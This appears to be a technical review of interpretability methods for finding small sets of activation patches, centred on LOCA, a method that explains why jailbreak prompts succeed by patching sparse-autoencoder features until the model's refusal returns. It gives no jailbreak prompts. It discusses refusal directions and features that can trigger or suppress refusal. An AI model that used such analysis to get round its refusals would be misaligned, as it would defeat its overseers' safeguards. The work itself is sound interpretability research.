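The search fails because the effects interact. The effect of $a$ overlaps with those of $b$ and $c$, while $b$ and $c$ reinforce each other. If the effects added up, $a$ and $b$ would reach 10 and the search would stop at two patches, the fewest possible. Whenever effects are additive, the search finds a smallest set, because after $k$ steps it has chosen the $k$ largest effects and no other set of $k$ patches has a larger total. If it first reaches the threshold at step $k$, then no set of $k-1$ patches could have reached it.

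How well greedy search works therefore depends on how close real effects are to additive. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured this in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question required two steps of recall, such as from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to his uncle, Scar. The reference prompt required only the first step. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and measured the effect of patching each of their 4,096 subsets at the last token. A patch counted as a flip if it made the model rank the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the final one, "Scar".

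An additive formula, scaled down by about 20%, fitted the effects well, with an $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90. Only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs interacted by more than the noise threshold. A greedy search would probably have come close to the smallest set in most cases. But Yavuz patched neurons at a single position in short questions. Patches to features at many positions in a long jailbreak can interact in more ways, because attention in later layers combines information from those positions.

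### Deleting patches one at a time

A deletion pass can remove unnecessary patches from the greedy result. The experimenter starts from the set that flipped the output, withdraws each patch in turn, and leaves it out if the output still flips. In the example, withdrawing $a$ leaves $b$ and $c$ with an effect of 10, so $a$ stays out. Withdrawing either $b$ or $c$ then undoes the flip, so both stay. The pass takes three more tests.

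Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass always reaches a subset-minimal set if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding patches never undoes a flip. Suppose the pass ends with a set $S$, but some proper subset $S'$ of $S$ also flips the output. Take a patch $p$ that is in $S$ but not in $S'$. The pass kept $p$ because withdrawing it left a set of patches that did not flip the output. But that set contained all of $S'$, which does flip the output, so by monotonicity it must have flipped the output too, which is a contradiction.

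The XOR network isn't monotonic. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ changes its output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. A deletion pass that starts from all six nodes removes only $v_6$, whatever order it tries them in, and stops at five nodes even though $v_1$ alone is enough.

A flip need not be monotonic either, because some reference values may favour compliance, and adding them can undo it. Suppose the model refuses when a score is positive, the target run scores −3, and three patches add 4, 3 and −3. The first patch alone raises the score to +1 and restores refusal, but adding the third lowers it to −2 and undoes the flip. All three together give +1. The experimenter starts with all three and tries withdrawing each in order. Withdrawing the first or the second would end the refusal, so both stay. The third can be withdrawn without ending it. The pass therefore leaves two patches,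 although the first alone would be enough.

A second pass would remove the extra patch. Repeating passes until no single patch can be removed always produces a locally minimal set. If the patches' effects are additive, that set is also subset-minimal, but if the patches interact, it may not be. For example, two patches might each undo a refusal separately but cancel each other when both are present. Removing both would then preserve the refusal, but removing only one would let the other undo it. Hadad and colleagues prove that infinitely many networks have this problem.

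Yavuz's data provide a little evidence about monotonicity. For 4 of the 32 questions, patching all 12 neurons did not flip the answer, and neither did patching any smaller subset. This is expected if flipping is monotonic, because any subset that flipped the answer would mean that the full set did too. Monotonicity could still fail in other cases.

One can also design the test to be monotonic. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits by requiring faithfulness for every combination of values the other components could take within a certain range. For patches, a similar test would count a set as successful only if it flips the output no matter which other candidates also take their reference values. Adding candidates to a successful set only removes combinations from the test, so the larger set also succeeds. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional candidate outside the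 set.

The notions also differ in how many tests they need. For $n$ components, Hadad and colleagues give about $\log n$ tests for a quasi-minimal set, $n$ for one deletion pass, and up to about $n^2$ for repeated passes. The method with the fewest tests finds a quasi-minimal set by binary search over an ordered list. It withdraws the first half and then tries more or fewer, depending on whether the output still flips, until it finds a point where one further withdrawal undoes the flip. With 20 patches, the binary search takes 5 tests, a single pass 20, and repeated passes at most 210. For patches, each test is one run of the model, so all three methods are practical.

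### Finding a smallest set

None of these methods guarantees a smallest set. A deletion pass only removes patches from its starting set, so an experimenter who starts with $v_2$ and $v_4$ in the XOR network will never find $v_1$.

Hadad and colleagues start instead from blocking sets. For patches, a blocking set is a group of candidates without which the output cannot flip, even if the experimenter applies all the others. If the flip is monotonic, every successful set must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Conversely, any set that contains a member of every blocking set must flip the output. If it did not, the candidates outside it would form a blocking set, and it would contain none of them. A smallest successful set is therefore a smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set.

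In the three-patch example, withholding $b$ leaves $a$ and $c$ with an effect of 8, so $\{b\}$ is a blocking set, as is $\{c\}$. $\{a\}$ is not, since $b$ and $c$ reach 10 without it. A hitting set must therefore contain both $b$ and $c$. Since this pair flips the output, no smaller set can do so, a conclusion the greedy search cannot reach.

Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in general, but existing solvers can often find one quickly. Hadad and colleagues start with blocking sets of one component, then add those of two, and so on, computing the minimum hitting set at each stage. Its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit and the search can stop.

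The researchers tested this on a network of 34 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using 50 images and blocking sets of at most three neurons. A verifier had to prove each circuit faithful for every small change to the image and to the replaced activations. Even for a network this small, each image needed thousands of proofs. As the theory requires, no circuit from a deletion pass was smaller than the lower bound. Some matched it, so for those images deletion had found a smallest circuit. The binary search was fastest but left larger circuits. The researchers did not run the minimality comparison on the paper's other networks, which had between 8 and 72 components.

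A search over sparse autoencoder features has far more candidates. A prompt of 512 tokens and a dictionary of 131,072 features give about 67 million possible patches and more than two quadrillion pairs of patches.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. One problem they study closely resembles LOCA's. Given a reference input and a set of target inputs, the task is to find at most $k$ neurons such that copying their activations from the reference run into each target run produces the reference output. This is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, so a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow and $k$ is small. If some widely believed conjectures are true,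 no efficient method can even guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that the quasi-minimal version is easy. They suggest this is why automatic methods, which often delete one component at a time, tend to return circuits with unnecessary parts.

These results are for the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. The problem would be trivial if effects were purely additive, and the effects of the neurons Yavuz tested are fairly close to additive. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but they think the existing evidence suggests otherwise.

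### What "minimal" means for LOCA

Kumar and Ahuja use "minimal" to mean that a set contains few patches. They treat "parsimonious" as a synonym, and their evidence for minimality is that LOCA needs far fewer patches than earlier methods. LOCA is a greedy search, and they report no deletion pass and no proof that fewer patches would fail.

LOCA does guarantee quasi-minimality, the weakest of the four notions, if we cut off the list of patches at the first flip. Removing the last patch then returns the model to the previous step, where it still complied. Any of the earlier patches could still be unnecessary, as $a$ was.

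A stronger check would take little extra computation. Kumar and Ahuja describe one jailbreak of Llama that took two patches at layer 11. The search had already shown that using no patches fails, as does using only the first, so one run with only the second would show whether the pair is subset-minimal. At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five patches. The search had tested five of their 31 proper subsets, so testing the other 26 would show whether the five patches are subset-minimal. Checking whether an entirely different set of four would have worked is much harder.

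### What to count

All of this assumes that size means the number of patches. Other measures can rank explanations differently. The table compares the two explanations that Kumar and Ahuja give for the same jailbreak.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches (token–feature pairs) | 5 | 2 |
| Distinct features | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3.95 | 2.98 |
| Length of the combined change | 1.86 | 2.11 |

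Counting distinct features makes sense if the reader's main work is to understand each feature. One feature at layer 3 appears twice, at two different punctuation marks, and the reader needs to interpret it only once. But this measure would also count a feature patched at 200 tokens as one change, which loses information about where in the prompt the jailbreak had its effect.

The size of the change also matters because a large change is more likely to push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In the last two rows of the table, which explanation is smaller depends on how size is measured. The layer 11 explanation is smaller when the changes are added up, but the layer 3 explanation has the smaller ordinary geometric length because its total is spread over more and smaller changes. Comparing sizes across layers is questionable, since the residual stream usually grows as layers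 add to it.

Another way to measure the size of a set is description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. Choosing one of 512 tokens takes 9 bits and choosing one of 4,096 features takes 12, so each patch takes 21 bits. With 131,072 features, each patch takes 26. Five patches from the smaller dictionary therefore take 105 bits and four from the larger one take 104, so using one fewer patch saves only one bit. The replacement values need no bits, because the reference run supplies them. Unlike a plain count of patches, description length depends on the size of the dictionary, but it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features, so a patch to a feature with no recognisable pattern takes as many bits as a patch to a clear one.

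### The dictionary, the layer and the flip test

A set of patches is minimal only relative to the patches the search could use. Suppose the activations of two runs at one token differ by (3, 4). With a dictionary containing only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), copying the whole difference takes two patches. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), one patch is enough. Without a dictionary, one patch per token would always be enough, because the difference between two activations is itself a direction. The number of patches is therefore meaningful only if the researcher fixed the dictionary before the search, for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

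The flip doesn't show that the dictionary's direction was right, either. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, in steering, behaviour alone does not determine which direction to add, and reports that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector worked nearly as well.

Changing the type of component can reverse what an experiment finds. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, first among attention heads and MLP blocks and then among single neurons. The head and block circuits were consistent within a task, but removing one task's circuit harmed another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were more specific to each task but much less consistent within it.

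The explanation in LOCA's example has two patches or five, depending on the layer chosen. Both numbers are correct, but each is the size of an explanation at one layer, not of the explanation for the jailbreak as a whole.

The flip test also affects which set is minimal. LOCA's test passes when the model's most likely first token matches that of the refusal. If the original reply and the refusal begin with the same word, such as "I", the test can pass before any patching, and the smallest set is then empty. Hadad and colleagues excluded one image from their study because of the same problem, since their test accepted a circuit with no neurons for it.

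The test could instead use the KL divergence from the refusal. In LOCA's example, the divergence is 0.77 after one patch at layer 11 and 0.04 after the second. At layer 3, the five patches bring it to 4.03, 2.71, 0.99, 0.77 and 0.40 in turn. If the test required a divergence below 1, one patch would be enough at layer 11 and three at layer 3. If it required a divergence below 0.1, the two patches at layer 11 would still be enough, but the five at layer 3 would not.

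Hadad and colleagues measured how the size of circuits in the digit network depends on the test, using ordinary deletion without proofs. When the circuit only had to keep half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, it needed 5.2 neurons on average. It needed 12.6 when the winning digit's logit had to stay within 2 of its original value, and 25.6 when every logit had to stay within 4. The tests differ in how much behaviour the circuit must preserve. A flip test requires little, which is one reason sets of patches can be so small.

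### Several minimal sets for one output

There can be more than one subset-minimal set. The XOR network has five, and they suggest different explanations of how it works. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ reads $x_2$ directly, while $\{v_2, v_4\}$ calculates it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Someone who found only $\{v_2, v_4\}$ would conclude that the network depends on a calculation it doesn't need.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this is normal in networks small enough to check completely. They trained such networks on logical functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. One network trained on XOR contained 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and preferring sparse circuits did not narrow them down to one.

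There is a theoretical reason to expect the same in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several circuits that share few components but are all faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that many of them must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the model's decision has some margin, nearly equal vectors lead to the same answer. The theorem does not show that these circuits are small enough for anyone to prefer them as explanations.

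A similar result holds for patches along the features of a sparse autoencoder. Its dictionary contains many more directions than an activation has coordinates, so the directions left after removing a handful of features normally still span the whole space. When they do, patching along enough of them copies the whole activation. If copying whole activations flips the output, there is therefore a successful set that avoids the removed features. That set might contain thousands of patches, so it is more useful to ask whether there is an alternative of about the same size as the original set.

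Yavuz exhaustively measured how many neurons a group needs to change a model's answer. The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing a group of 18 neurons changed a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In the three smaller models, the full groups of 12 neurons flipped the answers to 28 questions. Four neurons or fewer were enough for 21 of these questions, and a single neuron was enough for 8. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest set had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

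For 17 of the 28 questions, the group also contained two minimal sets with no neuron in common. These alternatives were more common when the model had favoured its answer by a small margin (13 of 15 questions) than by a large one (4 of 13). A small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome, which leaves more of the 12 neurons for a second set. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off between small and large margins was based on the first model's results. The study also identified the alternatives by comparing two logits, without having the model write out its answers.

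How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to support prediction or control, so several can be acceptable at once. This position suits LOCA's narrow question of what would have stopped the jailbreak, since two separate sets of patches can both be true answers. But, as with the OR gate, a second set of similar size weakens any claim that the jailbreak worked by suppressing a feature found only in the first.

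A report on a patching experiment should therefore call its result "a minimal set" rather than "the minimal set", and say which notion of minimality the researchers checked, among which candidates and with which flip test. They can look for alternatives with little extra work by excluding the patches they have found and running the search again. If the second search needs many more patches, the first set deserves more attention. If it needs about as many, the report should include both sets. Patches that recur across sets deserve more weight than the rest. Yavuz had one model write out its answer to the *Lion King* question with each of four different four-neuron sets patched. All four produced "Simba", and the same two neurons were in every set.

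### Small sets and complete ones

Kumar and Ahuja want few patches so that people can understand the explanation. They cite George Miller, who suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan, who argued in 2010 for a limit of about four. LOCA averages roughly six patches on Llama, which is within Miller's limit but above Cowan's.

The comparison is loose because these limits apply to items that a person has to hold in mind without help, whereas someone studying a jailbreak can write the patches down. The limits are also measured in chunks, so a reader who recognises three patches as changes to the same idea may remember them as one. But someone still has to find out what each patch's feature represents and why it matters at that token, so a set of 200 patches would leave most of the explaining to be done.

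The smallest set can leave out patches that matter. In the three-patch example, the smallest set is $b$ and $c$, which omits $a$, the patch with the largest effect when applied alone. The greedy set includes $a$ but doesn't show that the model can refuse without it. Reporting each patch's separate effect next to the smallest set would give the reader both facts.

A yes-or-no flip test makes the loss harder to notice. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz found that the effect grew smoothly as more neurons were added to the set. In the model where four neurons were enough to flip the answer, the other eight in the group still moved it further. A plot of the effect against the number of patches would show how much of the change the small set accounts for.

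## How is a small set of patches found?

At each step, a greedy search picks the patch that brings the output closest to the refusal, and the direct way to find that patch is to test them all. Suppose a jailbreak prompt has 200 tokens and the dictionary has 131,072 features. A single layer then has 200 × 131,072, or about 26 million, candidate patches, and each test requires a run of the model. At an assumed 50 runs a second, one round of tests would take six days, and a greedy search that stops after six patches would take five weeks. Testing every set of six patches is impossible, because there are about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$ such sets.

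The compute needed for exhaustive patching grows in proportion to the number of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, consider this prohibitive for the largest models, even without feature dictionaries. Researchers therefore estimate the effects of all the candidates at once, then patch only the few that look best.

### Estimating every patch at once

The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Let $M$ measure the output, let $h$ be the activation at one token in the target run, and let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to it. Then

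$$M(h+\delta) = M(h) + \nabla M(h)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(h)$ is the vector of rates at which $M$ changes as each coordinate of $h$ increases. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If the patch is small, or if $M$ changes at a nearly constant rate along it, the terms after the gradient term are negligible, and the patch's effect is about $\nabla M(h)^\top \delta$.

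A patch along the unit direction $v$ moves one component from its target value to its reference value, so $\delta = \big((h_{\text{ref}} - h)^\top v\big)\,v$. Substituting this gives the first-order score:

$$\text{score} = \big(\nabla M(h)^\top v\big)\,\big((h_{\text{ref}} - h)^\top v\big)$$

The first factor is the change in $M$ per unit of movement along $v$, and the second is the distance moved. If $M$ falls by 0.8 per unit and the patch moves the component by 1.5 units, the estimated effect is −1.2. Nanda introduced this approximation in *Attribution Patching*. It estimates the effect that activation patching measures directly.

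The saving comes from backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient at every token and layer. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compute all their estimates from two forward passes, which give $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. Scoring all 26 million patches then takes two matrix multiplications, one for each factor. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the two together require about 200 billion multiplications, roughly an eighth as many as one forward pass over the prompt.

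### What could change the output, and what did

Ranking features by the gradient alone can give a high rank to a feature that has the same value in both runs, because a large gradient means only that the output would change if the feature changed.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) ranks features by gradient on a few borderline requests that Gemma 2 answers. For a request to plan how to hug someone, the highest-ranked feature represents sexual content. Adding that feature makes the model refuse, so the gradient identified a feature that could cause a refusal. This doesn't show that the feature affected the model's original answer.

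Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, recommend the gradient for finding features to steer with, and the gradient times a difference in activation for estimating which features caused a reply. They have no reference run, so they measure the difference from the feature's average activation over many prompts. A feature scores high only if the output is sensitive to it and it is unusually strong on the given prompt.

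When there is a reference run, "actually caused" has the contrastive meaning given earlier. The score estimates how much of the gap between the two outputs would close if one component took its reference value. A feature that was weak or absent in the jailbreak run can therefore score highly if it was strong when the model refused.

Ranking by the difference alone fails in the opposite way. A jailbreak written as a long piece of fiction might differ from the plain request in hundreds of features for dialogue, characters and narrative, most of which have no influence on refusal. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of a similar problem with statistical rankings, which score features by how they vary with the output across prompts, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak".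 Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. One backward pass predicted both effects closely. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### When the gradient changes along the way

The first-order score assumes that the gradient stays constant from the start of a patch to the end. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that this approximation works badly on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

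Suppose the probability of refusal depends on one component $c$ through the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-c})$, and $c$ is −6 in the target run and 6 in the reference run. Patching $c$ raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.998. The first-order score multiplies the slope at −6, which is 0.0025, by the change of 12 in $c$, so it predicts a rise of only 0.03. A search that relied on this score would probably miss a patch that restores refusal by itself.

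Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, corrects for this by measuring the gradient at several points along the way. The exact effect of a patch is the integral

$$M(h+\delta) - M(h) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(h + t\delta)^\top \delta \; dt$$

and an average over $N$ evenly spaced points approximates it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla M\!\left(h + \tfrac{k}{N}\delta\right)^{\!\top} \delta$$

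With $N = 10$, the estimate in the sigmoid example is 0.994, and the true change is 0.995. Marks and colleagues also used ten points for their feature circuits. Their printed formula omits the division by $N$, and this omission would make the estimate about ten times too large.

They could do this because their model, Pythia 70M, is small. Ten backward passes can serve many components at once if none of them depends on another, as with all positions in one layer's residual stream. But if those passes move all the components together, each estimate describes a component's share of the joint change, which may not match its effect when patched alone. Measuring each component separately takes much more compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculated that for models of 8 billion parameters or more, ten points for each attention head would take about 25 days per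 task on one GPU.

Zhang and Wang's correction keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. An extra backward pass computes this term without constructing the Hessian $H$, which would be enormous. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so examining the component alone gives little idea of how far to trust its score.

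The correction improved the ranking of a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words. The head had the 7th largest true effect of 144 heads, but the first-order score ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. When patches are very large, the correction can overshoot. On one task with Pythia 410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. Each candidate needs its own extra pass, so in a search over 26 million patches this method is practical only for a shortlist.

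### LOCA step by step

Kumar and Ahuja use the plain first-order score and recompute it after every patch. They search within one layer at a time, using the successful jailbreak as the target run and the refused request as the reference run.

**Matching the tokens.** The patch at each token of the jailbreak needs a reference value, but the two prompts usually have different lengths. LOCA divides each prompt into three parts: the system tokens, the user's message, and the tokens that the chat template adds after it. The system tokens are identical in both prompts. Their activations are identical too, because attention doesn't use later tokens, so LOCA ignores them. The template tokens after the message are also the same in both prompts, but their activations differ because the messages before them differ. LOCA pairs these tokens one to one.

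Within the user's instructions, LOCA resamples the plain request's activations to match the jailbreak's length. If the request has 4 tokens and the jailbreak has 10, LOCA repeats activations, so the jailbreak's tokens might take their reference values from positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 in the request. If the jailbreak is shorter, LOCA skips some of the request's tokens. The pairing ignores meaning, so a token from a role-play introduction may receive its reference value from "How". Kumar and Ahuja call the scheme arbitrary, and even random pairing gave similar results.

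**Measuring the distance to the refusal.** LOCA tries to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions over the first token of the reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = KL(p_o \,\|\, p_j)$$

Here $p_o$ comes from the original request and $p_j$ from the jailbreak with all patches so far in place. Kumar and Ahuja prefer $\mathcal{L}$ to a logit difference because it doesn't require choosing particular tokens in advance. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $p_j(k) - p_o(k)$. The backward pass starts from this difference, so it favours changes that raise the logits of tokens more likely in the refusal and lower the others. If the two replies begin with the same word, the difference can be close to zero, and the gradient then gives the search very little guidance.

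**Scoring every patch.** For each token $i$ of the jailbreak and each decoder direction $v$, the score is

$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathcal{L}^\top v\big)\,\big((h_{o,\mathcal{M}(i)} - h_{j,i})^\top v\big)$$

where $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and $h_{o,\mathcal{M}(i)}$ is the activation at the matching token of the original request. A negative score predicts that the patch will bring the output closer to the refusal.

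**Applying the best patch.** LOCA picks the token and direction with the lowest score and replaces the activation's component along that direction with the reference component. It then runs the remaining layers to get a new $p_j$.

After applying a patch, LOCA computes new gradients with that patch in place, scores all the candidates again and applies the next patch. The method has no fixed stopping rule. In their experiments, Kumar and Ahuja always applied 20 patches and noted when the output first flipped. Someone who only wants an explanation can stop at the first flip.

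### A small example

Suppose the first token has only two possible values, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The model refuses the original request with probability 0.9 and the jailbreak with probability 0.1, so the divergence starts at 1.76, as in the Paris example. The table shows four candidate patches with invented values.

| Candidate | Target value | Reference value | Gradient | Score | Gradient after patching A | Score after patching A |
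|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.80 | −1.20 | | |
| B | 1.60 | 0.30 | +0.80 | −1.04 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.60 | −0.80 | −1.14 | −0.57 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.32 | −4.00 | −0.08 | −2.84 | −0.06 |

D has by far the largest gradient, but D itself hardly differs between the runs, so patching it would have little effect. A has the lowest score, and LOCA patches it first. This raises the probability of refusal to 0.33 and lowers the divergence to 0.71.

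LOCA now recomputes the gradients. In this example, A and B affect later layers in much the same way, so patching B adds little once A is patched. This makes C the best candidate. Patching it raises the probability of refusal to 0.58, which flips the output after two patches. A method that ranked the candidates only once would have patched A and B, reached 0.40, and needed C as a third patch.

The score predicted that A would lower the divergence by 1.20, but the actual fall was 1.05. The KL divergence is a convex function of the logits, and its slope flattens as the output approaches the refusal. If a patch changes the logits in proportion to its size, the score can therefore only overstate the improvement. In a real network, the logits respond nonlinearly to the patch, so the error can go in either direction.

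Even with new scores after each patch, LOCA is still a greedy search and can miss a smaller set.

### Ranking the patches only once

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods for finding features that affect refusal. Both rank the features once and take the highest-ranked ones. Neither was designed to find a few patches for a single jailbreak, so Kumar and Ahuja adapted them.

Lee and colleagues started from the refusal direction, a direction in the middle layers along which activations differ on average between harmful and harmless requests. They measured how far the last token's activation at layer 15 of Gemma 2 lies along this direction, and computed the gradient of that measure with respect to the activations at layer 5. A feature's relative gradient is the component of this gradient along the feature's decoder direction. They summed it over all the prompt's tokens, but acknowledged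 that the sum could hide what happens at individual tokens.

This uses the gradient alone. Kumar and Ahuja's adaptation averages the gradient over the tokens of both prompts and multiplies it by the difference between the two runs at each token. They use it to choose changes that raise the measure and so make refusal more likely.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected features in two stages. At each layer, they first kept the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. They then estimated the effects of these features with integrated gradients, averaged the estimates over tokens, and kept the top 20 across all layers. They added the first stage because attribution alone often selected features that seemed irrelevant, such as ones for creativity or programming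 syntax. This filter might discard features that affect refusal indirectly, so they applied it separately at each layer to reduce that risk.

Kumar and Ahuja's formula for their adaptation uses the gradient of the difference between the probabilities of the refusal's first token and the jailbreak reply's first token. It includes neither the cosine filter nor the integration.

| Method, as adapted to restore refusal | Measure of the output | Gradient | Choice of patches |
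|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Component along the refusal direction in a later layer | Average over the tokens of both prompts | Top 20 from one ranking |
| Yeo and colleagues | Probability of the refusal's first token minus that of the jailbreak reply's | Sum over the tokens of the jailbreak | Top 20 from one ranking |
| LOCA | KL divergence from the refusal's first-token distribution | Separate for each token | One at a time, with new scores after each |

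All three multiply the gradient by a difference measured separately at each token. Measuring the difference per token does not help much when the gradient is an average or a sum over tokens. If a feature's gradient is −1.6 at one token and +1.6 at another, the two cancel and the feature scores zero at every token, although a patch at either token alone could have a large effect. Even when the gradients don't cancel, a feature's tokens are ranked only by how much the two runs differ at each one, so the patch may land on a token that has no influence on the reply.

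To find out why LOCA needed far fewer patches than either adapted method, Kumar and Ahuja tested two weaker versions of it on Gemma 2. Both ranked the patches only once, and the first also averaged the gradients over tokens instead of keeping them separate for each token. The full method did better than both on every measure. Its advantage over the second version must come from recomputing the scores, since nothing else differs.

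This is good evidence about how to search for a small set of patches, but weaker evidence against the two earlier methods in their original form. Yeo and colleagues' method, in particular, was tested without the filter they considered essential, and it was designed to find features to scale throughout a prompt and its reply.

### Deleting from a large set, or learning a mask

A search can also begin with many patches and remove those that contribute least. Syed and colleagues find circuits this way, using first-order estimates to decide which network connections to prune. They report that this simple approach outperformed all earlier automated methods.

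Deletion has an advantage when patches work only in combination. Suppose two patches together raise a refusal score by 3, but either one alone leaves it unchanged, as in the AND gate. If $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of each patch applied, the effect is $3ab$. Both gradients are zero when $a$ and $b$ are zero, so a search like LOCA, which starts there, has no basis for choosing either patch. A deletion search starts with both patches in place. Removing either one lowers the score by 3, so the search keeps both.

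Choosing which patches to start with is difficult. Applying all 26 million is not sensible, because the dictionary's directions overlap heavily. A practical search might start with the thousand patches that have the best first-order scores, but that list could leave out patches that only work together.

A learned sparse mask avoids choosing patches one by one. Each candidate gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which sets the fraction of the patch to apply. An optimiser then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

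$$KL(p_o \,\|\, p_j(m)) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The second term penalises the total amount of patching, like the sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder. After many small steps, most of the numbers should be zero, and the patches to apply are those whose numbers are not.

This method is closely related to LOCA's because both start with the same information. When all the numbers are zero, the derivative of the divergence with respect to $m_i$ equals the first-order score of patch $i$. LOCA uses these scores to choose one patch and apply it in full. The mask method changes the numbers for many patches slightly, recomputes the derivatives and repeats, so it can lower the number for a patch that looked important early on but turns out to be unnecessary.

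Learning the mask may take hundreds of forward and backward passes, and the result depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher has to choose. The learned mask can also contain fractions such as 0.4. A component with a fractional mask value isn't patched, because its activation matches neither run, and rounding the fractions to 0 or 1 may undo the flip. Kumar and Ahuja don't compare LOCA with deletion or with masks, so their results don't show whether either method would find smaller sets than LOCA does.

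### How accurate are the estimates?

Kumar and Ahuja checked their scores on Llama by comparing the predicted change in KL divergence with the actual change for 28,000 patches (20 at each of seven layers for each of 200 jailbreaks). The correlation was 0.809. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested, and much smaller from layer 7 onwards. They attribute the larger errors to the number of non-linear steps between an early layer and the output.

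Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia 70M. First-order scores were accurate for most features but too low for some components in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients gave much better estimates.

A correlation of 0.809 means that the predictions account for about 65% of the variation in the actual changes. It doesn't show that the predictions are the right size, because doubling them all would leave the correlation the same. The 28,000 patches are also an unusual sample, since each had the best score among millions of candidates. A search that always picks the most extreme estimate will tend to pick estimates that are too extreme. More importantly, the check includes only patches that LOCA applied, so it can't reveal a patch with a low score that would have worked better.

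Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of this kind of mistake, a false negative. When attention is concentrated almost entirely on one token, its gradient is close to zero, as on the plateau of the sigmoid. A component can also affect the output through several routes whose effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one of them can hide the remaining effect. LOCA's repeated scoring helps somewhat, because an earlier patch may move the run off a plateau and raise the score of an overlooked candidate.

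Zhang and Wang compared first-order scores with exact patching for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, using pairs of sentences that differed in a name. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers, the correlations were 0.9999 and 0.9996. This accuracy may not carry over to LOCA, which compares very different prompts and selects the patches that it expects to have the largest effects. GPT-2 is a small model, the prompts in each pair were nearly identical, and most of the features had small effects, for which a straight line is a good approximation.

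The estimates were much worse for attention heads, which are larger units. The table gives Zhang and Wang's results for Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | First-order score | With second-order correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
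| Completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The correction removes most of the error on two tasks but very little on the factual one. An error above 50% among the most important components is large enough to change which ones a search chooses. The accuracy of first-order scores therefore depends heavily on the task, the model and the size of the unit, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

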